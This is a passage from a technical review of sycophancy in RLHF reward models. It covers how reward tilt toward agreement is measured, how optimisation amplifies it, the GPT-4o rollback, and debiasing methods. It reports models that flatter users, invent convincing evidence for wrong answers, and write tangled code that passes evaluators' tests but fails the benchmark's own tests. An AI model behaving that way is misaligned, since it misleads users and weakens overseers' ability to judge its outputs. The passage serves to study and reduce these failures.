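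The tilt is positive on one prompt in three, but the average tilt is −0.58. The tilts on the Great Wall and muscle prompts offset each other in the average, so it is better to report how many prompts have a positive tilt.

Shapira and colleagues found a positive tilt on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts. The share was slightly higher when the user challenged an earlier answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" than when the user tentatively suggested an answer. The share was similar for all three reward models.

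Newer reward models may do better. One of the three has the same DeBERTa-v3 architecture as the model that most often favoured agreement with the user on every question set in Fein and colleagues' test. Some of the prompts may also not belong in the count. In one of the researchers' prompt types, the user suggests the correct answer, so a positive tilt is desirable. In one of their sample prompts, the user asks for the assistant's favourite colour and guesses blue, which is not a misconception.

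Chance also adds to the count. If scores within each group have a standard deviation of one point, a tilt based on 64 responses of each kind has a 95% confidence interval of about ±0.35. A reward model with a true tilt of −0.2 on every prompt would still appear to favour agreement on about 13% of them. Scoring new responses to the prompts with positive tilts would show which tilts stay positive. The misconception test of Claude 2's reward model, described earlier, compared single responses, so its result for any one prompt is even less certain.

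### Responses written to order

Instructing a model to agree with or correct the user is an easy way to produce equal groups, but it can change more than the position the response takes. *FIGS* (2026) tested eight recent models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, with and without an instruction to prioritise accuracy. The instruction reduced sycophancy in all eight, but seven of them also failed more often to give users validation they deserved. Correcting responses written under a similar instruction may be colder than those a model would normally write, and a reward model that favours warmth would show a positive tilt as a result.

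The writer may also fail to follow its instructions. If a tenth of the responses in each group belong in the other, the measured tilt will be only 80% of the true one, assuming the misplaced responses have typical scores for the group they belong in. A grader who reads each response without knowing the writer's instructions can put it in the right group. The seven-step scale from Bhattacharjee and colleagues is suitable for this because it also identifies neutral responses and clarifying questions, which belong in neither group.

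The most faithful method is to let the policy answer normally and sort the responses afterwards, but this can take many attempts. If the policy agrees with a false claim 5% of the time, collecting 64 agreeing responses takes about 1,280. A compromise is to use instructed responses for the whole prompt set, then check a few dozen prompts with natural responses.

### Differences in length and tone

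Shapira and colleagues acknowledge that they did not control for length or emotional tone, either of which could easily affect their results. Fein and colleagues had a model lengthen correct maths solutions from an average of 171 words to 477, and compared both versions with the same wrong solutions. AllenAI-Llama-8B preferred the correct solution to the wrong one 81.2% of the time when the correct one was short and 56.2% when it was long. For DeBERTa, the figures were 49.5% and 83.7%. A long correction would therefore raise the measured tilt toward agreement in AllenAI-Llama-8B and lower it in DeBERTa.

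Hedging has a more consistent effect. When the researchers put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" in front of the correct answer, the five reward models chose it over a confident wrong answer an average of 22.6 percentage points less often. Hedged corrections can therefore distort the tilt just as they distort tests of raters.

*BiasReducer* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) also shows how much style can affect a reward model's choices. It used Chatbot Arena votes to build a test in which the style of the responses conflicts with people's preference. Five reward models, including a small Skywork-Reward-V2 model, chose the response people preferred between 20.3% and 50.7% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The test doesn't isolate agreement, but it is a good reason not to trust a measured taste for agreement when the responses aren't matched for style.

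The best control is to score the same responses under several versions of the prompt. Suppose the "yes, muscle turns into fat" responses lead the "no" responses by 0.5 points when the user says it does, by 0.3 when the user only asks, and by 0.1 when the user says it doesn't. Stating an opinion moves the lead by 0.2 in either direction. The remaining 0.3 doesn't depend on the user's opinion and may come from length, tone or factual errors in the reward model.

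As in the rater experiment, the responses can't open with phrases such as "You're right". The test could therefore miss a reward model that gives higher scores to responses with these phrases. A developer can check for this separately by scoring the same responses with and without the phrase.

### High scores that the mean conceals

Best-of-N selection can still return an agreeing response when the tilt is negative, as an earlier example showed. On the oak prompt in the invented table, it needs only one high score to do so.

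A few excellent corrections may also receive the highest scores on a prompt where most agreeing responses score slightly higher than most corrections. Shapira and colleagues therefore compared the upper tails of the two groups as well as their means, and found that the score distributions for individual prompts were skewed to different degrees.

A developer can report how often an agreeing response gets the highest score, or what share of the top-scoring 5% of responses agree with the user. Both figures should be calculated on responses in the proportions the policy naturally produces. If the test uses equal numbers of agreeing and non-agreeing responses, a kind that the policy almost never writes gets as many chances to rank first as one it writes all the time. Responses with extreme scores are also worth reading by hand, since a single odd response can produce an extreme score.

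### Opinions and advice

Both procedures work with little change on prompts that have no answer key, but the results need a different standard of comparison. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) used human votes as the standard. They generated 100 opinionated questions, such as whether modern art is just lazy compared with classical techniques. A language model rewrote a response to each question to make it more sycophantic, then rewrote the result to remove the sycophancy. Comparing the two rewrites, rather than a rewrite with the original, cancels out any general effect of rewriting.

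Three people judged each pair, and the majority chose the sycophantic version about half the time. Four reward models chose it at a similar rate. Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, acting as LLM judges, chose it about 75% to 85% of the time.

The match between the reward models and people offers limited reassurance, because two judges can each choose the sycophantic response in 50 of 100 pairs and still disagree about every pair. The researchers found substantial disagreement on individual pairs. Human votes are also an awkward standard, because people's taste for approval is what the test is meant to detect. The sycophantic rewrites could also be very effusive. One example praises the user's "insightful question" about exercise, so a judge might reject it for gushing rather than for agreeing.

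Reversing the user's stated opinion tests for sycophancy without human votes. In *From Constitutions to Control*, trained models rated the same poem, argument or maths solution once after the user said they liked it and once after they said they disliked it. The difference between the ratings measures sycophancy without anyone deciding how good the work is. To apply this to a reward model, a developer can write one favourable and one critical review of a poem and score both under each opinion. If the favourable review leads by 1.4 points when the user likes the poem and by 0.2 when the user dislikes it, the user's opinion raises or lowers the lead by 0.6 points. The remaining 0.8 points are a preference for the favourable review, which may be deserved.

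That study also shows why we shouldn't assume one reward model's result applies to others. The positive weight on sycophancy mentioned earlier came from a reward model fitted to Gemma 3's judgements. With the same written principles, the weight was close to zero for Qwen3 and negative for GPT-OSS.

A developer can run a similar reversal with a quarrel by writing up one dispute between two sisters twice, with the same facts, once in each sister's voice. The reward model then scores "you were right and she should apologise" against "she was right and you should apologise" under both accounts. If the first response scores higher both times, the model is rewarding agreement with whoever is speaking. The test needs a response that can't be true for both sisters, so "you were right to be angry" would not work, because both may have some reason to be angry.

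Tests that use advice prompts should control for warmth separately from agreement, because a kind response can still disagree. Each prompt needs four responses, with a warm and a cool version of both the response that agrees with the user and the one that disagrees. If warmth adds a point whether the response agrees or disagrees, and agreement adds nothing, the reward model is rewarding warmth rather than agreement. As before, some of the prompts should come from users who deserve support.

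## Predicting what training will do with a biased reward

Under the Bradley-Terry model, a reward tilt of half a point towards agreement corresponds to raters choosing the agreeing response over the correcting one 62% of the time. Training against that reward does not reproduce this rate in the policy, which might agree with a false stance in 41% of its responses or in 96%, depending on how strongly the developer optimises.

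Shapira and colleagues work out how these figures depend on the scores, the starting policy and the strength of optimisation. Their first three theorems take the reward as given, whatever mix of raters and motives produced it.

### How training reweights responses

As the first section explained, RLHF looks for the policy $\pi$ with the highest average score after subtracting a penalty for moving away from the starting policy, $\pi_{\text{base}}$. For one prompt, multiplying that objective by $\beta$ and writing out the penalty gives

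$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\beta r(x,y)-\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{base}}(y\mid x)}\right]$$

The two terms combine into a single logarithm that compares $\pi(y\mid x)$ with $\pi_{\text{base}}(y\mid x)\,e^{\beta r(x,y)}$. These products do not add up to 1 across all responses, but dividing them by their total, $Z_x(\beta)$, turns them into a probability distribution:

$$\pi^\star_\beta(y\mid x)=\frac{\pi_{\text{base}}(y\mid x)\,e^{\beta r(x,y)}}{Z_x(\beta)}$$

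The objective then equals $\log Z_x(\beta)$ minus the Kullback-Leibler divergence between $\pi$ and $\pi^\star_\beta$. The first term doesn't depend on $\pi$, and the divergence is zero when the two distributions match and positive otherwise, so $\pi^\star_\beta$ maximizes the objective.

Ideal training multiplies the starting probability of each response by $e^{\beta r}$, then rescales the results to sum to 1. If one response scores half a point higher than another, training multiplies the ratio of their probabilities by 1.65 at $\beta=1$, 7.4 at $\beta=4$ and 55 at $\beta=8$. Doubling every score has the same effect as doubling $\beta$, so a value of $\beta$ is hard to interpret without the scale of the reward model's scores.

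Theorem 1 applies this to any measurable behaviour $g$, such as agreeing with a false stance, giving a correct answer or hedging:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^\star_\beta}[g]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{base}}}[g]=\frac{\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_{\text{base}}}\big(g,\,e^{\beta r}\big)}{Z_x(\beta)}$$

Optimisation makes the behaviour more common exactly when the covariance is positive, which happens when the starting policy's responses that show the behaviour tend to have larger weights $e^{\beta r}$ than those that don't.

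### From 30% to 96%

Suppose the starting policy agrees with the user about the lightning-struck oak in 30% of its responses, and every agreeing response scores 0.5 while every correcting one scores 0. At $\beta=1$, the agreeing responses have a weight of $e^{0.5}=1.65$ and the correcting ones a weight of 1, so the share of responses that agree becomes

$$\frac{0.3\times1.65}{0.3\times1.65+0.7\times1}=41\%$$

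The same calculation gives the other figures in the table, which also shows two policies that rarely agree with the user at the start.

| Agreement before training | $\beta=1$ | $\beta=4$ | $\beta=8$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 41% | 76% | 96% |
| 1% | 1.6% | 6.9% | 36% |
| 0.1% | 0.16% | 0.73% | 5.2% |

Raters who choose agreement 62% of the time favour it by odds of 1.65 to 1. Each unit of $\beta$ multiplies the policy's odds of agreeing by 1.65, so at $\beta=8$ training has multiplied them by $1.65^8$, or about 55, which turns a mild preference into a near-certainty.

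### Why a policy that rarely agrees changes little at first

When a response either shows a behaviour or doesn't, Theorem 1 becomes

$$\text{change in share}=\frac{p^1p^0\,(m^1_\beta-m^0_\beta)}{Z_x(\beta)}$$

Here $p^1$ and $p^0$ are the starting shares of agreeing and correcting responses, and $m^1_\beta$ and $m^0_\beta$ are their average weights. The product $p^1p^0$ is 0.21 for the policy that starts at 30% and about 0.01 for the one that starts at 1%. At $\beta=1$, the first policy's agreement rises by 11 percentage points and the second's by 0.6.

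Shapira and colleagues conclude that amplification effectively disappears when the starting policy is confident in its own knowledge, whatever the user believes, but this holds only for weak optimisation. The policy that starts with 1% agreeing responses reaches 36% at $\beta=8$, because a small starting share delays the rise but doesn't prevent it. Only a policy that never produces an agreeing response is completely safe, since zero times a large weight is still zero.

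Theorem 2 covers weak optimisation across many prompts. If the covariance between the behaviour and the reward itself, averaged over prompts, is positive,

$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_{\text{base}}}(g,r)\big]>0$$

then there is some $\beta_0>0$ such that the behaviour becomes more common for every $\beta$ up to $\beta_0$. On a single false-stance prompt, the covariance between agreement and reward is $p^1p^0$ times the reward tilt. The direction of change on that prompt therefore depends only on the sign of the tilt, measured as in the previous section.

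Over a set of prompts, however, each tilt counts in proportion to $p^1p^0$. Suppose one prompt has a tilt of +0.5 and the policy agrees 30% of the time, while another has a tilt of −2 and the policy agrees 1% of the time. At $\beta=1$, agreement rises from 30% to 41% on the first prompt and falls from 1% to 0.1% on the second, so average agreement rises from 15.5% to 20.8% even though the average tilt is −0.75. To predict the direction of change, a developer should weight each prompt's tilt by $p^1p^0$, which is largest when the policy agrees half the time. Estimating this weight takes a few dozen natural responses per prompt.

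### When rare high scores take over

At larger values of $\beta$, the mean scores no longer reliably predict which responses training will favour. Shapira and colleagues construct a case in which every agreeing response scores 1, while corrections usually score 0 but occasionally much higher than 1. Training then favours agreement when optimisation is weak and correction when it is strong.

The same arithmetic can also produce a more worrying case, in which the tilt is negative but agreement eventually rises. Suppose every correction about the oak scores 1. Of the agreeing responses, 95% score 0 and 5% score 5, perhaps because they include a vivid and well-organised plan for a shelter. The tilt is −0.75, and the policy again starts with 30% agreement. At $\beta=0.25$ agreement falls to 27%, as the tilt predicts, so a developer who checked the policy early in training would see sycophancy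 going down. But agreement rises to 57% at $\beta=1$ and to 98% at $\beta=2$, where nearly all the agreeing responses include the vivid plan.

Best-of-N also depends on the highest scores, but through their rank rather than their size. Let $U_x(y)$ be the share of the starting policy's responses that score no higher than $y$. A response wins if none of the other $N-1$ draws beats it, which has probability $U_x(y)^{N-1}$, and any of the $N$ draws can be the winner. Best-of-N therefore multiplies each response's starting probability by $N\,U_x(y)^{N-1}$. With N = 16, this more than triples the probability of a response at the 90th percentile and divides that of a median response by about 2,000. Theorem 3 gives the resulting change in behaviour, assuming that no two responses tie for the top score:

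$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{best-of-}N}[g]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{base}}}[g]=N\,\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_{\text{base}}}\big(g,\,U_x^{N-1}\big)$$

Unlike the result for penalised training, this describes the procedure exactly, with no assumption that training reaches its optimum.

If every agreeing response outscores every correction, best-of-N returns an agreeing response whenever at least one of the N draws agrees. If 30% of the starting model's responses agree, that happens 76% of the time for N = 4 and 94% for N = 8, even if the score difference is only a hundredth of a point.

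Scores for agreeing and other responses usually overlap, so agreement rises much more slowly as N grows. If the scores in each group follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of one point, and the agreeing group's mean is half a point higher, best-of-N returns agreement about 41% of the time for N = 4, 50% for N = 16 and 58% for N = 64. Penalised training on the same overlapping scores still has an optimum of 76% agreement at $\beta=4$. A developer who finds little sycophancy under best-of-16 can't assume that reinforcement learning against the same reward model will produce as little.

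### Testing the predictions on language models

Shapira and colleagues tested whether the tilt predicts the direction of change in sycophancy. They measured the tilt on responses that other models were instructed to write, then sorted false-stance prompts by its sign. Next, they sampled natural responses from an open 8-billion-parameter model that had had supervised fine-tuning but no reinforcement learning, and applied best-of-N with the same reward model. As N grew, sycophancy rose on prompts with a positive tilt and fell on prompts with a negative one.

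The tilt and the selection both came from one reward model, so some match between them was likely. The result is useful because the tilt carried over from instructed responses to another model's natural responses, which the theorems do not guarantee.

The researchers also compared the same starting model with a version trained with reinforcement learning, and found more sycophancy in the trained version. This is weaker evidence for the theory because it is a single comparison and they do not report which reward model the training used. The measured tilts may therefore not describe the reward the policy was trained on.

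An earlier test at Anthropic gave mixed results. Sharma and colleagues optimised responses against the preference model used to train Claude 2, and tracked three kinds of sycophancy:

- Feedback sycophancy is how much more favourable the model's comments on an argument become when the user likes it than when the user dislikes it.
- Answer sycophancy is how much the user's stated view changes the model's accuracy on factual questions.
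- Mimicry sycophancy is how often the model repeats a user's mistake about who wrote a famous poem, such as attributing John Donne's "Song" to Sylvia Plath.

Answer and mimicry sycophancy fell when best-of-N sampling used a preference model to choose among up to 32 responses from a version of Claude 1.3. But mimicry sycophancy rose, along with feedback sycophancy, when reinforcement learning against the same preference model produced Claude 2.

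The starting policies differed, and by Theorem 1 that alone could reverse the direction of the effect. Another possible reason is that best-of-N applies the preference model directly to the test prompts, whereas reinforcement learning trains the policy on other prompts and relies on it to generalise to the test prompts. Sharma and colleagues leave the interaction between the preference model and the optimisation method to later work. They also point out that sycophancy was present before reinforcement learning began, and that training against a preference model that strongly penalised sycophancy should have removed it.

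### Effects that spread between prompts

The theorems assume that training can adjust the responses to one prompt without affecting the responses to any other. A real policy uses the same network for all prompts, so rewarding it for agreeing with users who are right may teach it to agree more in general. Sycophancy could then rise on false-stance prompts even if the reward model has a negative tilt on every one of them.

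Results from the open model OLMo 3 show how hard such changes are to trace. Yang and colleagues measured how often the model agreed with users' opinions and found that preference training added only 2.2 percentage points. The largest increase, 11.7 points, came in the final stage, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, such as passing a test. Rewarding correctness doesn't directly encourage a model to echo opinions, so this increase may be a side effect of training on other prompts. By contrast, Blank and colleagues found that the rate at which the model abandoned correct answers, on their test described earlier, rose in preference training and stayed stable in the final stage.

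Their OLMo result also shows how predicting from labels differs from predicting from scores, since an audit of the labels would have missed the rise. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) also did not find the signal in that data, and removing 30,000 suspicious pairs barely helped. The theorems can still apply in such cases because they depend on the scores that training implies, including scores for responses unlike any in the dataset.

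Studies may disagree partly because they measure change differently. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) argues that the rate at which a model changes its answer depends on both how far a user's claim moves the model and how firmly the model held its answer. Suppose a claim multiplies the odds of a wrong answer by 7.4 in two models. If one starts at 10% and the other at 1%, they end at 45% and about 7%. The first looks much more sycophantic, although the claim had the same effect on the odds. In the study, later training changed firmness far more than susceptibility to the claim. Reporting the change in log-odds alongside the percentages would help separate susceptibility from firmness.

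### When approval rises and correctness doesn't

A reward can also favour persuasive answers without favouring agreement with anyone. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether training against imperfect rewards makes a model's mistakes harder for people to catch.

In the reading task, a 7-billion-parameter model chose between two answers to a question about a passage of about 5,000 tokens and argued for its choice. The researchers trained it against two reward models, one based on Chatbot Arena votes and the other on people's judgements of similar arguments. In the programming task, another 7-billion-parameter model wrote Python programs and was rewarded for passing the two simplest tests for each problem. These imitated the few simple tests that people had written in a pilot study.

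People then judged outputs from before and after reinforcement learning, without knowing which was which. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes per question and could consult the passage, and ten students with programming experience had ten minutes per program. Both groups earned more money for correct judgements. In the last two columns, the false positive rate is the share of wrong outputs that people accepted as correct, counting only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

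| Task and reward | Rise in human approval | False positives before | False positives after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, Chatbot Arena reward model | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Reading, task-specific reward model | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three. The false positive rate rose by 24.1 points with the task-specific reward model and by 18.3 points in programming. With the task-specific reward model, people misjudged 58.5% of the trained model's answers, more than the 50% expected from random guessing.

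Lack of effort does not explain this, since the readers used their full three minutes before and after training, and the programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs. The researchers found that the trained reading model invented more convincing evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers. The trained programming model wrote tangled code that passed the evaluators' own tests. One such program passed all of them but only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests.

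As a control, Wen and colleagues trained models with a reward for actual correctness. Correctness improved, and the false positive rate rose much less. This suggests that the imperfect rewards, rather than reinforcement learning itself, caused the problem.

### What the reading model could not see

The reading experiment had a serious flaw, however. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'* (ICLR Blogposts), Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the study's code and found that training had cut each story off after 482 tokens. They gave GPT-4o the full and shortened versions, and it judged that the cut had removed information needed to answer about 86% to 88% of the questions. The reward models were never given the story, and scored each argument using only the question, the two possible answers and the argument itself.

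Under those conditions, neither the policy nor the reward model could usually tell which answer was right. In the terms of Theorem 1, the reward had almost no covariance with correctness, so optimising the reward could not improve correctness. The reward could still vary with how convincing an argument sounded. When the critics reran the original training, each policy gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time.

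Chandna, Fluri and Carroll then fixed the setup that used the Chatbot Arena reward model. They gave the full story to both the policy and the reward model, switched from Llama 2 to Llama 3.1, and had the policy reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas in the original setup it had stayed near 50%.

They also ran the new setup with the original cuts restored, so the story was missing again. Accuracy again stayed close to chance, so access to the story explains most of the improvement. But accuracy no longer fell as the reward rose, so the slight fall in the original depended on something else they had changed, either the model or the prompting.

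The original researchers replied to the critics that they had limited the information by design, since real evaluators often can't check a long source. This is true of some labelling work. But the paper presented the setup as standard and did not mention that the reward models had no access to the story. Few developers would knowingly train a model to answer questions about text it hadn't been given.

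The criticism does not undermine the finding that people accepted more wrong answers from the trained models. The study remains good evidence of what can happen when a reward can't detect correctness, but it no longer shows that ordinary RLHF usually has this effect. Nobody has shown the opposite either, because the critics did not rerun the human study. The repaired model still gets 28% of its answers wrong, and those answers might be more persuasive than before.

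Even then, people could accept fewer wrong answers overall. If they accepted 70.2% of the repaired model's wrong answers, about 20% of all its answers would be both wrong and accepted. Before training, with 51% of answers wrong and 46.7% of those accepted, the figure would be about 24%. The false positive rate alone doesn't show whether training left users with more false beliefs.

The programming result is less affected, but less certain than it first appeared. The critics found that training had cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions and had limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense code. They did not repeat that experiment or the reading experiment with the task-specific reward model, though that model also wasn't given the story.

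### Clicks from users

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll agree that optimising for approval can mislead people. They distinguish paid annotators' labels from feedback given by a product's own users, and say that optimising for user feedback has already misled people. The best-known example is the GPT-4o update of April 2025, introduced in the first section.

OpenAI began releasing the update on April 24 and finished the next day. By April 27 it had decided that the model was too sycophantic and had changed the model's standing instructions, and on April 28 it began restoring the previous version. The company wrote in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

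A calculation with invented numbers shows how adding a reward signal from users' clicks, as OpenAI did, can make a model more sycophantic even if the primary signal doesn't change. Suppose the primary signal's tilt on a false-stance prompt is −0.4 and the click signal's is +0.6. The developer adds the two, with some weight on the clicks, and trains at $\beta=4$ from a policy that agrees 30% of the time. For simplicity, all responses of the same kind get the same score.

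| Weight on clicks | Combined tilt | Agreement after training |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.4 | 8% |
| 0.5 | −0.1 | 22% |
| 1 | +0.2 | 49% |

In the middle row, the combined reward still favours correction, and training reduces agreement with false claims from its starting level of 30%. But users would compare the new release with the old one, and the new release agrees with false claims almost three times as often.

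OpenAI's checks before the release did not catch the problem. Its offline evaluations looked good, and it had no deployment test for sycophancy. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the company gave more weight to A/B tests, in which a small number of users had liked the new model. Those tests relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback. If a bias in that feedback had shaped the model, the same bias would have made the model look better in the tests.

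When a paid rater compares two responses to the same prompt, the user's mood and the topic are the same for both. Users' clicks on single responses lack that control, and users choose whether to click at all. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025), for example, trains on whether a user added a heart to a response. This signal is sparse, but the researchers chose it partly because it tracks longer-term satisfaction.

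*CharacterFlywheel* (2026), an account of building a chat model for a live product, describes three problems with a model that predicts users' feedback clicks. Users often clicked thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where polite farewells and flattery are common, so the click model rewarded flattery. They tended to skip clarifying questions and react to the final answer, so the click model scored long answers above asking what the user meant. The ratio of positive to negative clicks also varied with the kind of conversation, so the click model could predict well by recognising the kind of conversation, such as romantic role-play, without assessing the response.

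These biases mattered even though the click model agreed closely with the team's ordinary preference reward model about which versions of the chat model were better. Optimisation selects the individual responses that score highest, and agreement on whole versions does little to predict which those are. After a failed experiment, the team stopped using clicks as a direct reward for reinforcement learning and kept them only as an extra score for ranking sampled responses.

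OpenAI does not say whether its primary signal came from paid raters, so we can't tell from the GPT-4o episode how much more users' ratings favor sycophancy than paid labels do. A developer could measure the difference by training a reward model on each source and comparing their tilts toward sycophancy. The developer should then compare the combined reward's tilt with that of the reward behind the current release, as well as with zero.

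## Training a reward model to ignore agreement

A developer with a biased preference dataset can try to keep the bias out of the reward model during training. They can change the data by reweighting comparisons or adding new ones, or change the training objective to penalise scores that depend on agreement with the user.

Preference labels alone are not enough to train a reward model to ignore agreement. Suppose that in many comparisons the preferred response tells a user that their plan is sound. The plans may be sound, or the raters may have been kind. The prompts, responses and labels are the same in both cases, so any objective computed only from them has the same best solution. A reward model may still learn the right rule because of facts learned in pre-training, but the objective doesn't guarantee this.

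Each method therefore needs information from outside the labels. The most common kind is a record of which responses agree with the user, but this doesn't show whether each response should have agreed.

### Reweighting the comparisons

Reweighting multiplies each comparison's loss by a weight $w_i$:

$$-\sum_i w_i\log\sigma\big(r(x_i,y_{w,i})-r(x_i,y_{l,i})\big)$$

In the invented dataset of 1,000 mixed pairs, 800 users are right, and the agreeing response wins 760 pairs. A developer who knows only which response agrees could multiply the weight of the 240 pairs that the correcting response wins by 3.17. Agreeing and correcting responses would then each win half of the total weight, so agreement would no longer predict the label.

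But this overcorrects, because agreement is usually deserved in this dataset. Multiplying the weight of every win for correction by 3.17 lowers the agreeing response's log-odds by 1.15 for every user. The weight on agreement therefore falls from 0.66 to −0.49, so the reward model learns to penalise agreement.

A developer who also knows which users are right can estimate the agreement weight, $a=0.66$, and multiply the weight of each win for agreement by $e^{-a}=0.51$ instead.

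| Reweighting | Weight on agreement | Agreeing response wins, user right | Agreeing response wins, user wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.66 | 85% | 40% |
| Wins for correction × 3.17 | −0.49 | 64% | 17% |
| Wins for agreement × 0.51 | 0 | 74% | 26% |

In the last row, the agreeing response still wins 62% of the weighted pairs because most users are right. Multiplying the weight of every pair with a mistaken user by 2.9 would bring that to 50% without changing the other figures in the row. The 1,000 labels would then be equivalent to only about 590 equally weighted ones. The correction assumes that the effects of agreement and correctness are additive, and it still depends on 200 mistaken users.

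Deleting suspicious comparisons is a cruder form of reweighting. Li, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance*, tested deletion on a bias towards bold text and lists. It reduced the reward model's preference for those formats from about 90% to about 50%, but lowered the model's accuracy on four parts of a standard benchmark by 3.7 to 7.6 percentage points.

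Some methods described as debiasing have a different aim. *Debiasing Online Preference Learning via Preference Feature Preservation* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) presents a method meant to stop a model drifting towards a few popular qualities over repeated rounds of training. It estimates how often people's choices depend on qualities such as tone or clarity, then keeps those proportions fixed. If people reward agreement, a method like this would preserve that preference.

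### Adding comparisons

A developer can also copy each comparison, reverse the user's stance in the copy and keep the original label. For example, a vote for "yes, lightning avoids that oak" then appears once with a user who believes it and once with a user who doesn't. Agreement with the user therefore predicts exactly half the labels. Unlike the crossed data described earlier, this method doesn't require an answer key. It assumes only that the better answer doesn't depend on what the user believes, which is reasonable for facts but not for questions about the user's own tastes.

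The copies stop the user's stance from predicting which answer raters preferred, but they preserve the raters' mistakes. In the invented dataset, the correct answer would win 85% of the time on questions the original users got right and 60% of the time on questions they got wrong, whatever the new user believed. If raters had chosen the false answer 60% of the time on the questions the original users got wrong, the reward model would learn to prefer the false answer on those questions, even when the new user believed the correct one.

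*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) describes a broader form of augmentation. A language model first lists the qualities that should affect the score. It then rewrites responses to improve or worsen one of those qualities, creating pairs in which one response is clearly better. Other pairs differ only in features that shouldn't matter, and the reward model learns to ignore those differences.

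Applied to agreement, such a neutral pair might contain the same correct answer with and without "You're right". A simple way to train on it is to count it as half a win for each response:

$$-\tfrac12\log\sigma(d)-\tfrac12\log\sigma(-d)$$

Here $d$ is the difference between the two scores, and the loss is lowest when $d=0$. The outside information comes from the language model's list. If the list includes "supports the user", the added pairs would strengthen the bias.

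### Penalising scores that depend on agreement

*Beyond Reward Hacking* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) starts from counterfactual invariance. A reward model is invariant to a feature $Z$ if changing $Z$, along with everything that $Z$ causes in the text, would leave the score the same. Testing this directly requires two versions of every response, which are hard to write. The researchers therefore enforce statistical independence between scores and $Z$, a weaker condition that any invariant reward model must satisfy if their causal assumptions hold.

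Their objective adds a penalty to the Bradley-Terry loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{BT}}+\lambda\,\mathrm{MMD}\big(P(r\mid Z=0),\,P(r\mid Z=1)\big)$$

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) measures how different two distributions are by finding the smooth function whose average differs most between them. It is zero when the distributions match. The developer must label each response with its value of $Z$. A larger $\lambda$ pushes the score distributions for agreeing and other responses closer together.

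The reward distributions for agreeing and correcting responses should not always match. Suppose a perfect reward model gives every correct response 1 point and every incorrect one 0, and 80% of users are right. Agreeing responses then average 0.8 and correcting ones 0.2, so the penalty applies even though the scores depend only on correctness. If equal numbers of users are right and wrong, both averages are 0.5, so the penalty does not apply. The penalty is therefore safest on data where users are right about half the time.

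Wang and colleagues also tested a conditional version, which compares scores separately within the preferred responses and within the rejected ones. If every label were right, all preferred responses would be correct and the perfect reward model would not be penalized. With the invented raters, 89% of the preferred agreeing responses are correct, but only 50% of the preferred correcting ones are. The perfect reward model is therefore still penalized, though for a gap of 0.39 points instead of 0.6, because the conditional version relies on the labels to identify warranted agreement.

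To test the method on sycophancy, the researchers added "Yes, you are right." to the preferred response in 80% of comparisons and to the rejected response in the other 20%. They trained reward models on this data, trained policies against them, and sampled 50 responses to each test prompt. With an ordinary reward model, all 50 responses contained the phrase for 92.67% of prompts. The unconditional penalty reduced this to 62.64% and the conditional one to 19.78%.

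These figures could overstate the change. If every response had the same independent chance of containing the phrase, the three results would imply chances of 99.8%, 99.1% and 96.8%. The chances probably varied between prompts, so the true averages may be further apart, but the published measure can't show by how much.

The user in the published prompt template always suggests the correct answer. "Yes, you are right" is therefore always true, and the method scores better on the test when it suppresses warranted agreement.

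Li and colleagues use mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another and can detect relationships of any shape. Their method, called DIR, looks for a reward model that maximises

$$I(\text{choice};\,x,y,\bar y)-\lambda\, I(\text{choice};\,b)$$

The first term is the information that the prompt and the two responses give about the choice, and the Bradley-Terry loss is used as a proxy for it. The second term is the information that the choice gives about a bias label $b$, such as which response contains a flattering phrase. The developer has to supply $b$ for every comparison.

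Mutual information is hard to calculate exactly, so DIR trains a small classifier, $q$, to predict $b$ from $h$, the difference between the reward model's internal representations of the two responses. The penalty is

$$\mathbb{E}_{p(h,b)}\big[\log q(b\mid h)\big]-\mathbb{E}_{p(h)p(b)}\big[\log q(b\mid h)\big]$$

The first average uses each comparison's own label, and the second uses labels from randomly chosen comparisons. The two averages are equal when $h$ doesn't help predict $b$. Training alternates between improving the classifier and changing the reward model so that the classifier fails. If the classifier is good enough, the penalty is an upper bound on the information the developer wants to remove.

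This objective also penalises justified agreement when most users are right. If 80% of correct responses agree with the user, a perfect judge's choices carry 0.28 of a possible 1 bit about which response agrees. The figure is zero when half the users are right.

Li and colleagues tested DIR by adding "Yes, you are right." to one response in 20%, 40% or 80% of comparisons. The phrase was in the preferred response in 30%, 50% or 70% of the altered pairs. They then measured accuracy on ordinary test pairs and on pairs where the rejected response began with the phrase. In the most biased setting (80% of pairs altered, with the phrase in the preferred response in 70% of those), the phrase lowered an ordinary reward model's accuracy from 86.4% to 79.7%. With DIR, accuracy fell from 87.2% to 86.2%.

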